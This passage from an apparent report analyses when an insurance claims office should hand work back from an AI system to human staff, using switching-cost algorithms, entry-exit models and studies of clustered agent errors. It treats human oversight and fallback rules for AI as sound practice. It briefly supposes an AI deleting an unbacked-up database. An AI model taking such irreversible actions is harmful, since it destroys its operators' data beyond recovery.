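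The office acts at the ends of the band because the best choice there no longer depends on the future. When the tally is at $300,000, the cheapest way to have the AI in charge today is to have used the human team until now and then paid $60,000 to bring the AI back. So whatever happens next, some plan that is best in hindsight has the human team in charge at this point, and the office can switch to the team without risking that staying with the AI would have turned out better.

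#### Why the ratio is 3

Suppose the AI has five bad months and then five good ones. The office loses $300,000 before it falls back, and another $300,000 by keeping the human team while the AI would have been cheaper. Switching to the human team and back costs $300,000 more, so the cycle costs $900,000. The clairvoyant can keep the AI throughout, keep the human team throughout, or switch at the perfect moments. Each plan costs $300,000 per cycle, so the ratio is 3.

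Interruptions lower the ratio of the office's cost to the clairvoyant's. When a good month interrupts a bad spell, the office needs one more bad month to reach its trigger, which costs it another $60,000. The interruption also raises both work-function accounts by $60,000 over the cycle, so the clairvoyant pays $60,000 more too. If interruptions add X dollars to each cost over the cycle, the ratio is (900,000 + X) ÷ (300,000 + X), which is never more than 3.

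A different band would do worse. If the office switched each way after three net months, an AI that alternated between three bad months and three good ones would cost it $660,000 per cycle, against $180,000 for the clairvoyant, a ratio of 3.67. With a band of eight months, the corresponding figures are $1,260,000 and $300,000, a ratio of 4.2. Borodin and colleagues proved that no deterministic rule for two states can guarantee a ratio below 3.

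Counting good months in the AI's favour also matters. Borodin and colleagues describe a simpler rule for two states with equal switching costs, in which the operator stays in one state until the running cost incurred there equals the cost of one move, then switches and restarts the count. This applies the break-even rule in both directions and has a guarantee of 4. But it subtracts nothing for good months, so a few bad months scattered over several years would eventually force a fallback from an AI that is nearly always better.

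#### Unequal switching costs

The unequal costs of the two moves don't affect the ratio, because fallbacks and redelegations alternate. Charging $150,000 for each would therefore change any total by at most $90,000. Zhai and colleagues prove a version of this for electricity plans, where customers pay a fee only when they cancel a fixed-rate contract. They show that charging half the fee in each direction gives the same total if the customer starts and ends on the same kind of plan.

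If the costs were equal, the gap would run from −$150,000 to +$150,000 instead of from −$240,000 to +$60,000. It would still be $300,000 wide, so the office would still wait for a net five months in each direction.

For a related problem, Lechowicz, Christianson and colleagues (2023) suggest a cruder method in *Online Conversion with Switching Costs*, using an upper limit on the switching cost in both directions. If the claims office assumed $240,000 for each move, it would put the round trip at $480,000 and wait for eight bad months, three more than necessary.

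Adding a third option, such as the previous version of the software, weakens the guarantee. If switching between any two options costs the same in both directions, the best possible ratio rises to 5. If the costs differ by direction, the guarantee can weaken further, because a cycle through all three options may cost more one way round than the other. Borodin and colleagues multiply their guarantee by the largest ratio between the costs of the two directions. With only two options that factor is always 1, because every round trip uses both moves equally often.

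#### Moving the work gradually

Zhai and colleagues also give a randomised version of the two-way rule, with a ratio of 2. The chance that the human team is in charge is proportional to the tally, so it is 20% at $60,000 and 40% at $120,000.

An operator can get a similar result without randomizing by moving that share of the work. The office would give its human team a fifth of the claims after one bad month, two-fifths after two, and so on. If the steps are small and the switching cost is proportional to the share moved, a full cycle costs $600,000 instead of $900,000. Recruitment and training costs, at $11,000 per assessor, are fairly close to proportional. The $40,000 cost of renewed validation isn't, and neither is the $20,000 fee for leaving the vendor, because the office can't leave one-fifth of a contract.

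#### How the rule performs on real data

A guarantee of 3 describes the worst sequence of months, and results on ordinary sequences are usually better. Zhai and colleagues tested their rule on electricity use in 114 apartments and on prices from New York suppliers, with a $100 cancellation fee. Compared with staying on one supplier's variable-rate plan, the deterministic rule saved 14.6% on average, and the best plan in hindsight saved 16.2%. The randomised rule saved up to half a percentage point more than the deterministic one.

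This test was fairly easy because it covered only a year and the best plan typically made a single free switch from a variable rate to a fixed one. An AI that gets better and worse several times a year would be harder to handle.

The two-way rule can also cost more than cruder rules. In the example year of nine bad months followed by three good ones, an office using it falls back after five months and keeps its human team to the end of December. This costs $720,000: $300,000 in excess loss, $240,000 for the fallback and $180,000 in lost savings once the AI has recovered. On the same accounting, the three-month rule costs $600,000 and keeping the AI all year costs $540,000, though neither approach has a guarantee. The two-way rule's cost is 2.4 times the clairvoyant's $300,000, which is still within its guarantee.

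### Conditions on the guarantees

The ratios cover only excess losses and switching costs, so they would be lower for total spending. In a bad spell of 12 months, an office using the break-even rule spends $1,680,000 in total and the clairvoyant spends $1,440,000, a ratio of 1.17. A manager may find it more useful to know that the rule never costs more than $240,000 extra in one spell than that its ratio is 2.

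The office also has to know its losses as they happen. If wrong payments come to light six months late, it won't see four months of losses until the tenth month. By then it has lost $600,000, and the fallback brings the total to $840,000, or 3.5 times the clairvoyant's bill. Zhao and colleagues note that an outcome revealed late can help somebody assess a decision afterwards but can't guide it. The operator needs an earlier signal, such as a weekly audit of a random sample of claims. It also has to estimate what the human team would have cost while the AI was working, and how the AI would have done while the team was working, because the tally depends on both.

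A slow exit has a similar effect. Two months of hiring after the trigger would raise the office's worst ratio from 2 to 2.5. Hsu and Tseng allow for periods when their device can't send an update, and prove that no online rule can guarantee a finite ratio if those periods have no maximum length. The triggers are also based on the fallback's price staying at $240,000, but it may rise as people lose practice.

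The most serious condition is that no single error can be very large. The break-even rule works because losses build up gradually, which gives the office time to react. If the AI wrongly pays out $5 million in one night, the office passes its trigger before it can react, and its total bill is at least $5,240,000, nearly 22 times what the clairvoyant would have paid. The task-system model avoids this problem by letting the operator see each cost before incurring it. Coşa and Eliáš explain that without this advance view, no rule could guarantee any ratio, because one cost might be arbitrarily large.

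An operator can restore a guarantee by limiting how much the AI can lose between two checks. If that limit is m, the office has lost less than F + m when it switches back, so it pays less than 2F + m in total. With a limit of $24,000, the worst ratio is 2.1. The limit has to cover everything the AI does between checks, because a cap on each claim would still let it wrongly pay thousands of small claims overnight. Some harms can't be limited this way, such as the deletion of a database that nobody has backed up. The operator has to withhold permission for such actions, because a trigger based on accumulated losses would take effect only after the data was gone.

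## Setting a trigger with a statistical model of failures

The break-even rule and the two-way tally need no forecast of the AI's performance. But an office that has used its AI for a year or two can use its record of how the AI's performance has changed to choose a trigger with a low expected cost. If the office misreads that record, it will choose the wrong trigger.

The model tracks the gap, which is the AI's monthly running cost minus the human team's. In the claims office, the gap is +$60,000 in a bad month and −$60,000 in a good one. In practice, it could be any amount and could change a little every month.

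### Dixit's model of entry and exit

Economists first studied this problem for companies deciding whether to be in a market. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) models a firm that can enter a market, leave it and enter again, paying an unrecoverable cost each time. The price of its product follows a random walk, so past changes don't help to predict the next one.

If the price were certain to stay where it is, the firm would enter once the price covered its variable cost plus interest on the cost of entry. By the same reasoning, the claims office would fall back as soon as the AI cost only $1,000 a month more than the human team, since that is the monthly interest on a $240,000 fallback at 5% a year.

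Dixit finds that when the price is uncertain, the firm should wait for a higher price before entering and a lower one before leaving. Between these two triggers, an idle firm stays idle and an active firm stays active because the price may reverse and make a move unnecessary, which is hysteresis again. Dixit's later article *Investment and Hysteresis* (1992) uses this idea to explain why real firms stay in business for long periods while making operating losses. For the same reason, it may be sensible for an office to keep a slightly worse AI for several months.

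### Calculating the triggers

For the claims office, suppose the gap is a random walk with no trend and a volatility σ of $30,000 per square-root month. The gap then typically changes by $30,000 over one month and only $60,000 over four, because ups and downs partly cancel. The office can again use the average of $150,000 for k, the cost of each move. Interest over a few months is small enough to ignore.

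The office falls back when the gap rises to h and returns the work to the AI when the gap falls to −h. To find the best h, suppose the AI is in charge and the gap is x, between −h and h. The office can fall back now or wait until the gap reaches h or −h.

- If the gap reaches h first, the office would have fallen back anyway, so moving early adds no switching cost.
- If the gap reaches −h first, the early fallback was unnecessary, and the office has paid 2k for a round trip.

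Falling back now avoids the gap in the meantime. For a random walk, the expected total of the gap before it reaches either trigger is x(h² − x²)/(3σ²), and the chance that it reaches −h first is (h − x)/(2h). Moving early is therefore worthwhile if

x(h² − x²)/(3σ²) > 2k(h − x)/(2h).

Dividing both sides by h − x gives x(h + x)/(3σ²) > k/h. At the trigger itself x equals h and the two sides are equal, so 2h³ = 3σ²k and

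h = (3σ²k/2)^(1/3).

With the office's figures, h is about $59,000 a month. The next table compares the two sides at smaller gaps.

| Current gap | Expected loss avoided by falling back now | Chance the fallback is unnecessary | Expected cost of the unnecessary round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $12,400 | 41% | $124,500 |
| $30,000 | $28,300 | 24% | $73,400 |
| $50,000 | $17,600 | 7% | $22,300 |
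| $55,000 | $8,600 | 3% | $9,500 |

In each row, the office does better by waiting. The avoided loss is lower at $50,000 than at $30,000 because an office at $50,000 is so close to its trigger that it would probably fall back soon anyway.

*Optimal Trading with Linear Costs* (de Lataillade, Deremble and colleagues, 2012) uses the same comparison for a trader who switches between the largest permitted bet on a rising price and the largest on a falling one. It also explains that a trader who follows the more obvious rule, switching whenever the expected future gain exceeds the trading cost, will switch too early because the calculation leaves out the trader's own later decisions. *Optimal multi-asset trading with linear costs* (2019) traces the cube root to work from 1994.

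#### How costs and volatility change the triggers

Because of the cube root, the triggers change proportionally less than the switching cost. If the office cut the cost of a move eightfold, to $18,750, its trigger would only halve, to about $29,000. Even at $150 a move, the trigger would be nearly $6,000 a month. Dixit's *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis* (1991) makes the same point, using explicit formulas to help show why hysteresis matters even when decisions are only slightly irreversible. The cube root also limits the effect of errors in estimating the switching cost. An office whose true switching cost is twice its estimate should have used a trigger of $74,000 instead of $59,000, which is a fairly small mistake.

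The cube root doesn't apply to every problem. *Switching Cost Models as Hypothesis Tests* (2018) considers a decision-maker who can choose any point on a continuous scale and whose loss grows with the square of the error. The tolerable error then grows with the fourth root of the switching cost, so halving the tolerable error requires cutting the switching cost to one-sixteenth. An operator might face this problem when deciding how often to adjust the largest claim that the AI may pay on its own.

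Volatility affects the trigger more. Doubling σ to $60,000 raises the trigger to about $93,000. An office can estimate σ from the standard deviation of the monthly changes in its gap, but an estimate from 12 changes is typically off by about a fifth, which shifts the trigger by about 13%. Random variation in the claims also makes the gap look more volatile than it is, so the office may wait too long.

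#### When the gap tends to close

Vendors fix faults, so a large gap may tend to shrink. Suppose half of it disappears in an average month. A $60,000 gap then leads to expected losses of $60,000 + $30,000 + $15,000 and so on, for a total of $120,000, which is half the cost of a fallback. If the office followed the random-walk formula, it would fall back at this gap and lose money on average.

*Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, studies a broad class of such processes. Higher sunk costs tend to widen the gap between the triggers, but the effect of higher volatility can depend on how the uncertainty arises.

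Sometimes it is best to have no triggers. Xia and Yao (2026), in *Optimal Two-Mode Switching with Setup Costs for a Controlled Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Process*, study a quantity that keeps returning to a typical level, which depends on which of two modes is in use. Their example is customer goodwill under light or heavy advertising. Depending on the costs, the best policy may have two triggers, a single trigger with no way back, or no switches after the start. The difference in profit between staying in one mode forever and staying in the other determines which of these is best. An office can make that comparison before it calculates any trigger.

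### Current losses and accumulated losses

Dixit's trigger depends only on the current gap, while the worst-case tally adds up past gaps until they reach $300,000. The two can lead to very different decisions:

| What happens to the gap | Trigger at $59,000 a month | Trigger at $300,000 accumulated |
|---|---|---|
| It jumps to $100,000 and stays there | Fall back at once | Fall back after three months |
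| It jumps to $100,000 for one month, then disappears | Fall back just before the AI recovers | Keep the AI |
| It stays at $20,000 for years | Never fall back | Fall back after 15 months |

If the gap is a random walk, the office should act on the current gap. Past losses can't be recovered and don't help to predict future ones, so waiting for them to build up wastes money. The accumulated trigger is better when the office has too little history to estimate σ or doesn't know whether a sudden change will last. It also catches a moderate but persistent loss, which a trigger based on the current gap would miss.

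Using the wrong model could give the claims office a very poor trigger. The office's gap is always either +$60,000 or −$60,000, so a trigger of $59,000 would make it switch at every change of spell, just as it would if it considered only running costs.

When the gap has two values, the office needs to know how long bad spells last. Suppose a bad spell has the same chance of ending every month, however long it has lasted, and good spells are at least as long on average. Suppose also that falling back and later returning to the AI system costs as much as five bad months. The office should then fall back as soon as it knows a bad spell has begun if bad spells average more than five months, and never fall back if they average less. In the first case it has no reason to wait, because it would learn nothing about when the spell will end.

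But the office may not know that a spell has begun, since one bad month might be chance. In *Sequential tracking of an unobservable two-state Markov process under Brownian noise* (2019), the decision-maker keeps a running estimate of the hidden state and switches when the estimate crosses a threshold, unless switching costs so much that it is never worthwhile. Past losses matter again, as evidence of the AI's state. Suppose a good AI has a bad month one time in five and a bad AI four times in five. An office that initially considers the two equally likely should be 80% sure that the AI is bad after one bad month, and 94% sure after two, if the AI's state hasn't changed in between.

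An office with some confidence in its random-walk model could use both triggers and fall back when either is reached. The accumulated trigger would stop a slow loss from continuing for years. But the office would lose the worst-case guarantee of 3, because the current-loss trigger can cause extra round trips.

### When one failure makes another more likely

A random walk treats each change in the gap as unrelated to the last, so it can't describe the clusters of mistakes that Yan and colleagues study. They model these clusters with a Hawkes process, in which every event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Seismologists use similar models for aftershocks.

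The count includes two kinds of incident. In a state incident, the AI gets a fact about its project or surroundings wrong. In an action incident, it tries to do something invalid. One coding agent tried to read a script from the wrong location, although its earlier search had found the right one. Three minutes later it reported that a setup step was missing, even though it had inspected the code containing that step.

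The rate of incidents of type i at time t is

λᵢ(t) = μᵢ + Σ φᵢⱼ(t − s),

where the sum covers every earlier incident, s is the time of that incident and j is its type. The background rate μᵢ applies even when nothing has gone wrong yet. The function φᵢⱼ is the boost from an earlier incident, which fades with time.

In Yan and colleagues' simulator, the background rate for both types together is 0.6 incidents per unit of time. One incident raises the rate by 0.5, to about 1.1, and this boost shrinks to about 0.1 after one unit of time. Over a long enough period without checking, each incident directly causes an average of 0.5 more. Those cause others in turn, so each background incident leads to an average of two incidents in total, including itself. If the boosts were 50% stronger, the total would be four.

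#### Evidence from agent logs

Yan and colleagues tested whether incident history helps predict errors in two collections of real agent runs. In each, they compared a Hawkes model with a model that had the same background information but no incident history.

The first collection, AgentLogs, contains records of coding agents working on GitHub. The models were fitted on 85 sessions and tested on 78 later ones, which contained 52 incidents. The Hawkes model's log-likelihood, a standard measure of how well a model predicts data, was higher by 15.3, with a 90% interval from 6.1 to 25.2. On average, it assigned about 34% more probability per incident to what actually happened. About two-thirds of the improvement came from predicting when errors happened and the rest from predicting their type.

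This is weak evidence for clustering. Of the 78 sessions, 49 had no incidents, 21 had one and eight had several, so only 23 incidents followed an earlier one in the same session. Yan and colleagues had also already explored the data with a smaller test set of 26 sessions, where the improvement was 5.8 and its 95% interval included zero.

The second collection comes from ODCV-Bench, a set of tasks in which an agent's goals conflict with its constraints. It has 270 failures in 9,017 decisions, across 950 runs and 12 AI models. The Hawkes model again predicted better, by 4.2 units of log-likelihood per 1,000 decisions, with a 90% interval from 1.9 to 7.0. The failures are mostly technical, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist or leaving out a required argument, whereas a claims office would worry more about wrong payments that the system makes with confidence.

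Neither test shows that one error causes the next. As Yan and colleagues acknowledge, a hard task can produce several errors in a row even if none leads to another. A person who takes over can stop the AI's earlier mistakes from causing new ones, but will face the same difficulty if the task itself is hard.

#### A simulated supervisor

Yan and colleagues then built a simulation in which a supervisor decides when people should take over. Each run lasts eight units of time, and the supervisor makes a decision every twentieth of a unit. Under human control, a person chooses how to do the work and how much effort to put into checking the AI's contributions. Checking weakens the boost from earlier incidents, and full effort removes it, but background incidents continue. Under AI control, a fixed AI does the work with almost no checking.

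Human control has a fixed cost of 3.25 per unit of time, compared with 1.5 for the AI, and each handoff costs 0.2. The supervisor sets the rate at which a handoff happens, not its exact moment. Even at the highest rate, a takeover takes a quarter of a time unit on average, so Yan and colleagues leave emergencies to a separate override.

The supervisor is trained by trial and error with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method. Its inputs are 40 counters, 20 for each type of incident, rather than the true incident rates. The counters go up by one at each incident and then fade at different speeds. The score for a run is the project's benefits minus operating costs, handoff costs and a heavy penalty for instability. All the scores are negative, and higher is better.

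| Policy | AI in charge at the start | Human in charge at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best policy with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Learned policy with fading counters | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned policy without them | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI throughout | −98.1 | n/a |
| Human throughout | n/a | −96.0 |

The learned policy with counters beat permanent AI control by 4.5 points and permanent human control by 1.4. Without the counters, a supervisor that began with a human in charge did worse than one that never switched, so being able to switch doesn't help if the supervisor times its switches badly.

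Fading counters fall between a trigger based on current losses and one based on accumulated losses, and an office could keep a simple one by hand. It might add a point for each wrong payment an audit finds and halve the total each week. Eight errors would then count as eight points when found and as one point three weeks later. But with two other learning algorithms, SAC and DDPG, the versions with counters scored no better than the versions without.

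#### How costs and clustering change the amount of human control

Yan and colleagues trained new policies after changing one feature of the simulation at a time. The table gives the share of each run that people spent in control.

| Change | AI in charge at the start | Human in charge at the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 58.4% |
| Clustering halved | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Clustering 50% stronger | 73.6% | 98.1% |
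| Human fixed cost 25% lower | 76.0% | 99.6% |
| Human fixed cost 25% higher | 13.7% | 19.1% |
| Handoff fee halved | 45.4% | 58.1% |
| Handoff fee doubled | 43.0% | 82.5% |

Clustering strongly affects how much work the supervisor gives to people. When clustering is at half its normal strength, the supervisor almost never calls in a person, and when it is at one and a half times its normal strength, people do most of the work. An operator who wanted to use such a policy would need a much better estimate of clustering than 23 repeat incidents can provide.

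Stronger clustering also led to slightly fewer incidents, because people took over more often. When the AI was in charge at the start, the average fell from 5.6 incidents per run at the weakest setting to 5.1 at the strongest. A manager looking only at incident counts might conclude that the AI had become safer.

Higher handoff fees tend to keep the work with whichever side started it. Doubling the fee raised human time from 58% to 82% in runs that began with a person and lowered it from 46% to 43% in runs that began with the AI. This is the hysteresis that Dixit found, although the effect is much stronger from a human start. An operator therefore has reason to choose carefully who does the work first, since a high fee may keep that choice in place long after the reason for it has gone.

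Small differences in these results may be noise from training. Lowering the handoff fee can't make the best possible policy worse, yet halving it slightly lowered the score from an AI start, from −93.6 to −93.7. It also slightly reduced switching from both starts, when one would expect an increase. Yan and colleagues' intervals exclude variation between training runs, so the 1.4-point advantage over permanent human control is less certain than its interval suggests.

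The handoffs are also cheap, each costing less than 1% of the fixed cost of keeping a person in control for the whole run. By comparison, the claims office's average move costs 12.5% of a year's spending on its human team. Policies that switch once or twice in a run would be far less attractive if switching cost as much as it does at the office.

#### Assumptions about people and detection

Yan and colleagues tested the control policy only in simulation, and they assumed that checking reduces later errors. The experiments they cite, in which feedback from people helped models repair code, make this plausible but don't show how large the reduction is per hour of checking. If the true effect is smaller than they assumed, the simulation overstates the value of a human takeover.

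The simulation's assumption that errors are detected promptly may not hold either. In the log study, reviewers labelled errors afterwards, sometimes with evidence that nobody had when the error occurred. If an audit takes a month to find a wrong payment, the office would learn of it after much of the boost had faded.

Even when a problem is visible, somebody has to act on it. The takeover condition in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) includes the chance that a person will override the machine. When the person is more likely to step in, human control begins at a smaller cost advantage. By the same logic, an office whose supervisors are busy with other work will fall back later than its written trigger implies.

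Finally, the people in Yan and colleagues' simulation work equally well and cost the same however long the AI has been in charge. In an office where skills fade, the human team's running cost rises while the AI does the work, so the gap looks smaller and the trigger is harder to reach, even if the AI hasn't improved.

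## Comparing the AI with a baseline that is no longer running

The two-way tally needs a monthly running cost for both the AI and the human team, but the team produces no new figure while the AI handles all the claims. The team's last figure becomes less useful every month because the claims and the people change.

If the baseline is a simple rule or an earlier version of the software, the office can run it on last month's claims and calculate what it would have cost. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) studies an engineering problem of this kind. The operator uses a machine's observed behaviour to reconstruct the disturbances that hit it, then calculates how well each unused controller would have performed. This works only if the choice of controller doesn't affect the disturbances. An insurer can't fully rely on the same assumption about claims, since people who submit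 false ones may learn what the current system lets through. The office also can't use this method if the baseline is ten assessors, because no calculation can reproduce their judgement.

### When the operator can simulate both options

Suppose for now that the office could calculate both costs. Fiat and colleagues devised a rule for this situation in the early 1990s, and Antoniadis and colleagues generalise it to task systems. The operator keeps a running total of what each option would have cost if used from the start. The operator uses the first option until its total would exceed a small budget, then switches to the second with a budget twice as large, then back to the first with the budget doubled again, and so on.

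Here is the rule applied to the claims office, with six bad months followed by good ones. The first budget is $60,000. Each total counts only the cost above that month's cheaper option, and the team's total includes $240,000 for falling back on the first day.

| Month | AI's total by the end | Team's total by the end | Current budget | In charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60,000 | $240,000 | $60,000 for the AI | AI |
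| 2–4 | $240,000 | $240,000 | $240,000 for the AI | AI |
| 5–6 | $360,000 | $240,000 | $480,000 for the team | Team |
| 7–10 | $360,000 | $480,000 | $480,000 for the team | Team |
| 11 | $360,000 | $540,000 | $960,000 for the AI | AI |

In month 2 the AI's total would pass $60,000, so the team's turn comes next, with a budget of $120,000. The team's total is already $240,000, so the office skips that turn and gives the AI a budget of $240,000. The AI keeps the work until month 5, when the office falls back to the team. In month 11 the team's total would pass $480,000, so the office returns to the AI. By then the office has paid $780,000 in excess losses and switching costs, compared with $360,000 if it had kept the AI throughout.

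The rule costs at most nine times as much as the better of the two options. Let L be the last budget and B the better option's total cost. Each earlier turn costs at most twice its budget, once for using the option and once for undoing its moves. The earlier budgets add up to less than L, so those turns cost less than 2L. Both options have already exceeded budgets of at least L/4, so L is less than 4B and the earlier turns cost less than 8B. If the better option is in use at the end, the last turn adds at most B, for a total of at most 9B. If the worse option is in use, the total is at most 6B.

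The growing budgets make the office slower to react. From month 11, it would go through ten more bad months before falling back again, while the two-way tally always triggers a switch after a net five. This delay is consistent with the doubling rule's guarantee, which compares the office only with the better single option, not with a plan that switches at the right moments.

#### Combining an AI with a robust algorithm

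For two fixed options, the tally's guarantee of 3 is clearly better. The doubling rule is useful because each option can itself be a policy that moves between many states. Antoniadis and colleagues use it to protect against bad predictions. They combine a policy that follows the AI's suggestions, except where a nearby state has a much lower cost, with a robust algorithm that doesn't use the AI. They measure the AI's error as the total distance, over time, between the states it suggests and those of a good plan. If that error is 5% of the plan's cost, the first policy costs at most 1.2 times as much as the plan. The combination costs at most nine times as much as the better policy, and therefore at most 10.8 times as much as the plan.

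That is worse than the robust algorithm alone unless the problem has many states. With 12 staffing plans to choose from each week, the best deterministic guarantee without predictions is 23, so 10.8 is an improvement. With five or fewer plans, that guarantee is at most 9, and the combination can't beat it.

A randomised rule from Blum and Burch removes most of the factor of nine. The operator assigns each policy a probability and lowers it as that policy's costs mount. If the AI's probability falls from 60% to 45%, an operator using the AI switches away from it with a probability of 15/60, or 25%. This avoids the constant switching that would come from drawing a new policy every month. The expected cost is at most 1 + ε times the better policy's cost, plus a term proportional to D/ε, where D is the highest switching cost and ε is a small number the operator chooses.

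A smaller ε brings the operator closer to the better policy in the long run but raises the fixed term. Suppose D is $150,000 and the unstated constant in that term is 1. If the better policy costs $10 million in total, the best ε is about 0.1, and the operator pays up to $2 million extra. If the better policy costs $100 million, the best ε is about 0.03, and the extra cost is about 6.5%.

Both rules compare the operator with one policy held throughout. *Mixing predictions for online metric algorithms* (Antoniadis, Coester and colleagues, 2023) instead compares the operator with a plan that moves between several AI advisers. If the plan can switch without limit, the best achievable ratio of the operator's cost to the plan's grows with the square of the number of advisers. If the plan switches rarely enough, the operator can keep its cost within a factor of (1 + ε)² of the plan's, but halving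 ε cuts the permitted number of switches to about a quarter.

### The price of staying close to a good AI

An operator with a good AI may want a promise that protection against bad advice will worsen results by no more than, say, 10% when the advice is right. *Smoothed Online Optimization with Unreliable Predictions* (Rutten, Christianson and colleagues, 2022) shows that tightening this margin can greatly increase the worst-case ratio. In ski rental, halving the margin roughly doubles the ratio. In the paper's general problem, the ratio grows exponentially as the margin shrinks, so halving the margin roughly squares the ratio. A ratio of 20 at a 20% margin would become 400 at 10% and 160,000 at 5%.

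Sometimes no finite ratio is possible, depending on how quickly the running cost rises with distance from the best option. Suppose switching between the best option and another one costs $100,000. If the other option costs at least $50,000 more per period to run, a rule can stay within 50% of a perfect AI's cost and still limit its losses from a bad AI. If it costs only $20,000 more, no deterministic rule can do both.

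Rutten and colleagues' algorithm shows where the expense comes from. It leaves the AI only when the margin is large enough to cover the cost of switching to the robust option and back. In the claims office, the round trip costs $300,000 and the first month with the human team saves $60,000, so a 10% margin has to reach $240,000, which means the AI must have cost $2.4 million since the office last adopted it. An AI that was bad from the start, at $160,000 a month, would reach that after 15 months, with an excess loss of $900,000. With a 50% margin, the wait would be only about three months. An AI that had performed well for five years at $40,000 a month would already have cost $2.4 million, so the office could leave almost as soon as a bad spell began.

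To compare the AI with a baseline that is no longer running, the operator needs to keep records. Rutten and colleagues prove that, in the general case, a broad class of rules that consider only the current position, costs and advice can't both stay close to a good AI and limit the damage from a bad one.

#### Decisions on a line

The trade-off is much milder when the decision is a single number and the running cost is convex, which means that a point halfway between two choices never costs more than the average of the two. The number might be the share of claims that the AI decides. The operator can then move part of the way towards the AI's advice instead of choosing between following and ignoring it. Rutten and colleagues give a rule for this case and a limit that no deterministic rule can beat:

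| Margin over a perfect AI | Ratio their rule guarantees | Lowest ratio any rule could guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 21 | 1.25 |
| 20% | 66 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 231 | 5 |
| 5% | 861 | 10 |

The gap between the last two columns is wide, and a better rule may exist. But halving the margin increases even the guaranteed ratio by less than a factor of four.

This gives an operator a reason to make partial fallback possible, since an operator that can only switch everything over at once may face the harsher trade-off. The assumption that costs are convex needs checking, because a half-sized human team may need the same manager and software as a full one, which could make splitting the work more expensive than giving it all to the AI or all to the human team.

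In *Optimal robustness-consistency tradeoffs for learning-augmented metrical task systems*, Christianson, Shen and Wierman also find that an exponential trade-off is unavoidable in general. This is compatible with Blum and Burch's rule, which stays within a factor of 1 + ε of both policies, because their bound also includes a fixed term that depends on the highest switching cost. That term eventually becomes small relative to the operator's other costs if the switching cost has a ceiling, but not if the AI can keep moving further from the baseline. The exponential trade-off therefore matters most when the cost of going back grows the longer the AI runs.

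#### Leaving only after an error

Other algorithms check for direct evidence that the AI was wrong. *Robustifying Learning-Augmented Caching Efficiently without Compromising 1-Consistency* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies a computer's fast memory, which holds a limited number of pages of data, with an AI suggesting which page to remove. Its method, GUARD, follows the suggestions until the computer needs a page that it removed earlier in the same phase of work. GUARD then protects that page for the rest of the phase and removes a random unprotected page instead of the suggested one. Correct suggestions never trigger this protection, so it doesn't worsen performance when the AI is right. With room for 100 pages, the worst-case ratio is about 12.4.

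One objection to comparing the AI's running total with the fallback's is that it detects errors late. If the fallback is also performing badly, the AI can make many mistakes before its total looks worse. A claims office could instead treat each successful appeal as evidence of an error and have people handle similar claims for the rest of the quarter. But appeals reveal only some errors, since a claimant who received too much money is unlikely to appeal.

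*AdaSwitch* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts in a conservative mode, moves to one that uses a forecast of future requests, and returns to the conservative mode when the accumulated forecast error reaches a threshold. It can switch many times. The guarantee requires that past decisions have only a limited effect on the best result still available. A hotel booking meets this condition because it occupies a room for only a few nights, but a decision to let the whole human team go may not.

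### When the operator sees only one option

With a human baseline, the office usually sees the costs of only the option in use. It can compare the two by switching between them, but every switch costs money. When a switch costs about as much as the worst possible round, regret over T rounds grows roughly with √T if the office sees both options' costs every round, and roughly with T^(2/3) if it sees only the cost of the option in use. Over 1,000 rounds, that is about 32 units compared with about 100.

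The second figure comes from a trade-off between detecting a difference and ignoring it. Suppose one option loses 0.1 units less per round than the other, but chance variation in a single comparison is about 1 unit. The operator then needs about 100 comparisons to detect the difference, and the switching adds about 100 units of loss. Ignoring the difference for 1,000 rounds would also add 100 units. This is the hardest case, because a larger difference is easier to detect and a smaller one adds less loss when ignored.

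Watching each option for longer doesn't solve the problem, because their costs may rise and fall together. If the AI costs $160,000 in a stormy March and the team costs $100,000 in a quiet June, the office can't tell how much of the difference is due to the weather. In the hardest sequences of costs, only observations close to a switch help to compare the two options.

#### The effect of a warm-up

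Coşa and Eliáš study a harder version, in which the operator learns an option's cost only after observing it for m steps in a row. Their algorithm normally follows one option. At random moments it starts a trial of a randomly chosen option, waits the required m steps, records a single cost, updates its probabilities and goes back to following one option. During a trial it makes the lowest-cost moves it can from its last known position instead of following the option under test.

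Its regret is proportional to m^(2/3) × OPT^(2/3), where m is the length of the warm-up and OPT is the total cost of the best single option. If OPT grows eightfold, regret grows only fourfold, so it halves relative to OPT. An eightfold longer warm-up also multiplies regret by four. The algorithm then starts trials one-sixteenth as often, because each takes longer and yields no more information, and spends about half as much time on them.

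Coşa and Eliáš also prove a lower bound of order OPT^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, so no algorithm can do much better as OPT grows. The proof covers only the shortest warm-up, m = 2, so a better algorithm's regret might grow less than fourfold when the warm-up is eight times as long.

These results describe long-run growth, and the claims office may never operate long enough for them to apply. The guarantee requires OPT, measured in switching costs, to be far larger than the cube of the product of m and the number of options. With two options and m = 2, that cube is 64, or $9.6 million at $150,000 a move. The office would need more than 13 years of constant $60,000 monthly losses just to reach that figure. Even for a small operator, though, a baseline that takes longer to start calls for fewer trials, and the operator will know less about it.

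### Scheduled trial periods

When the human team is in charge, the office can see both costs, because running the AI on the same claims without letting it decide them is inexpensive. Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* that seeing both costs under only one of the two options is enough to bring regret back to about √T, even if the operator sees no costs at all while using the other.

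Under the paper's rule, comparison probing, the operator starts a trial of the human team with a small, fixed probability in each round that the AI is in charge. The operator returns to the AI as soon as the team's total cost since the trial began is no longer lower than the AI's. An unsuccessful trial therefore adds at most one round's loss and two switches, while a successful one becomes the fallback.

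In the claims office, an unsuccessful trial could cost $360,000, which covers a round trip and one month's loss. Each month the office delays a trial that would have lasted costs up to $60,000. Over five years, the best balance is one trial every 19 months on average, which limits regret to about $2.3 million. An office that never checked could lose $3.6 million. Because full-scale trials reduce the worst case by little more than a third, the office should look for a smaller test, such as a trial in one region that needs only one or two assessors.

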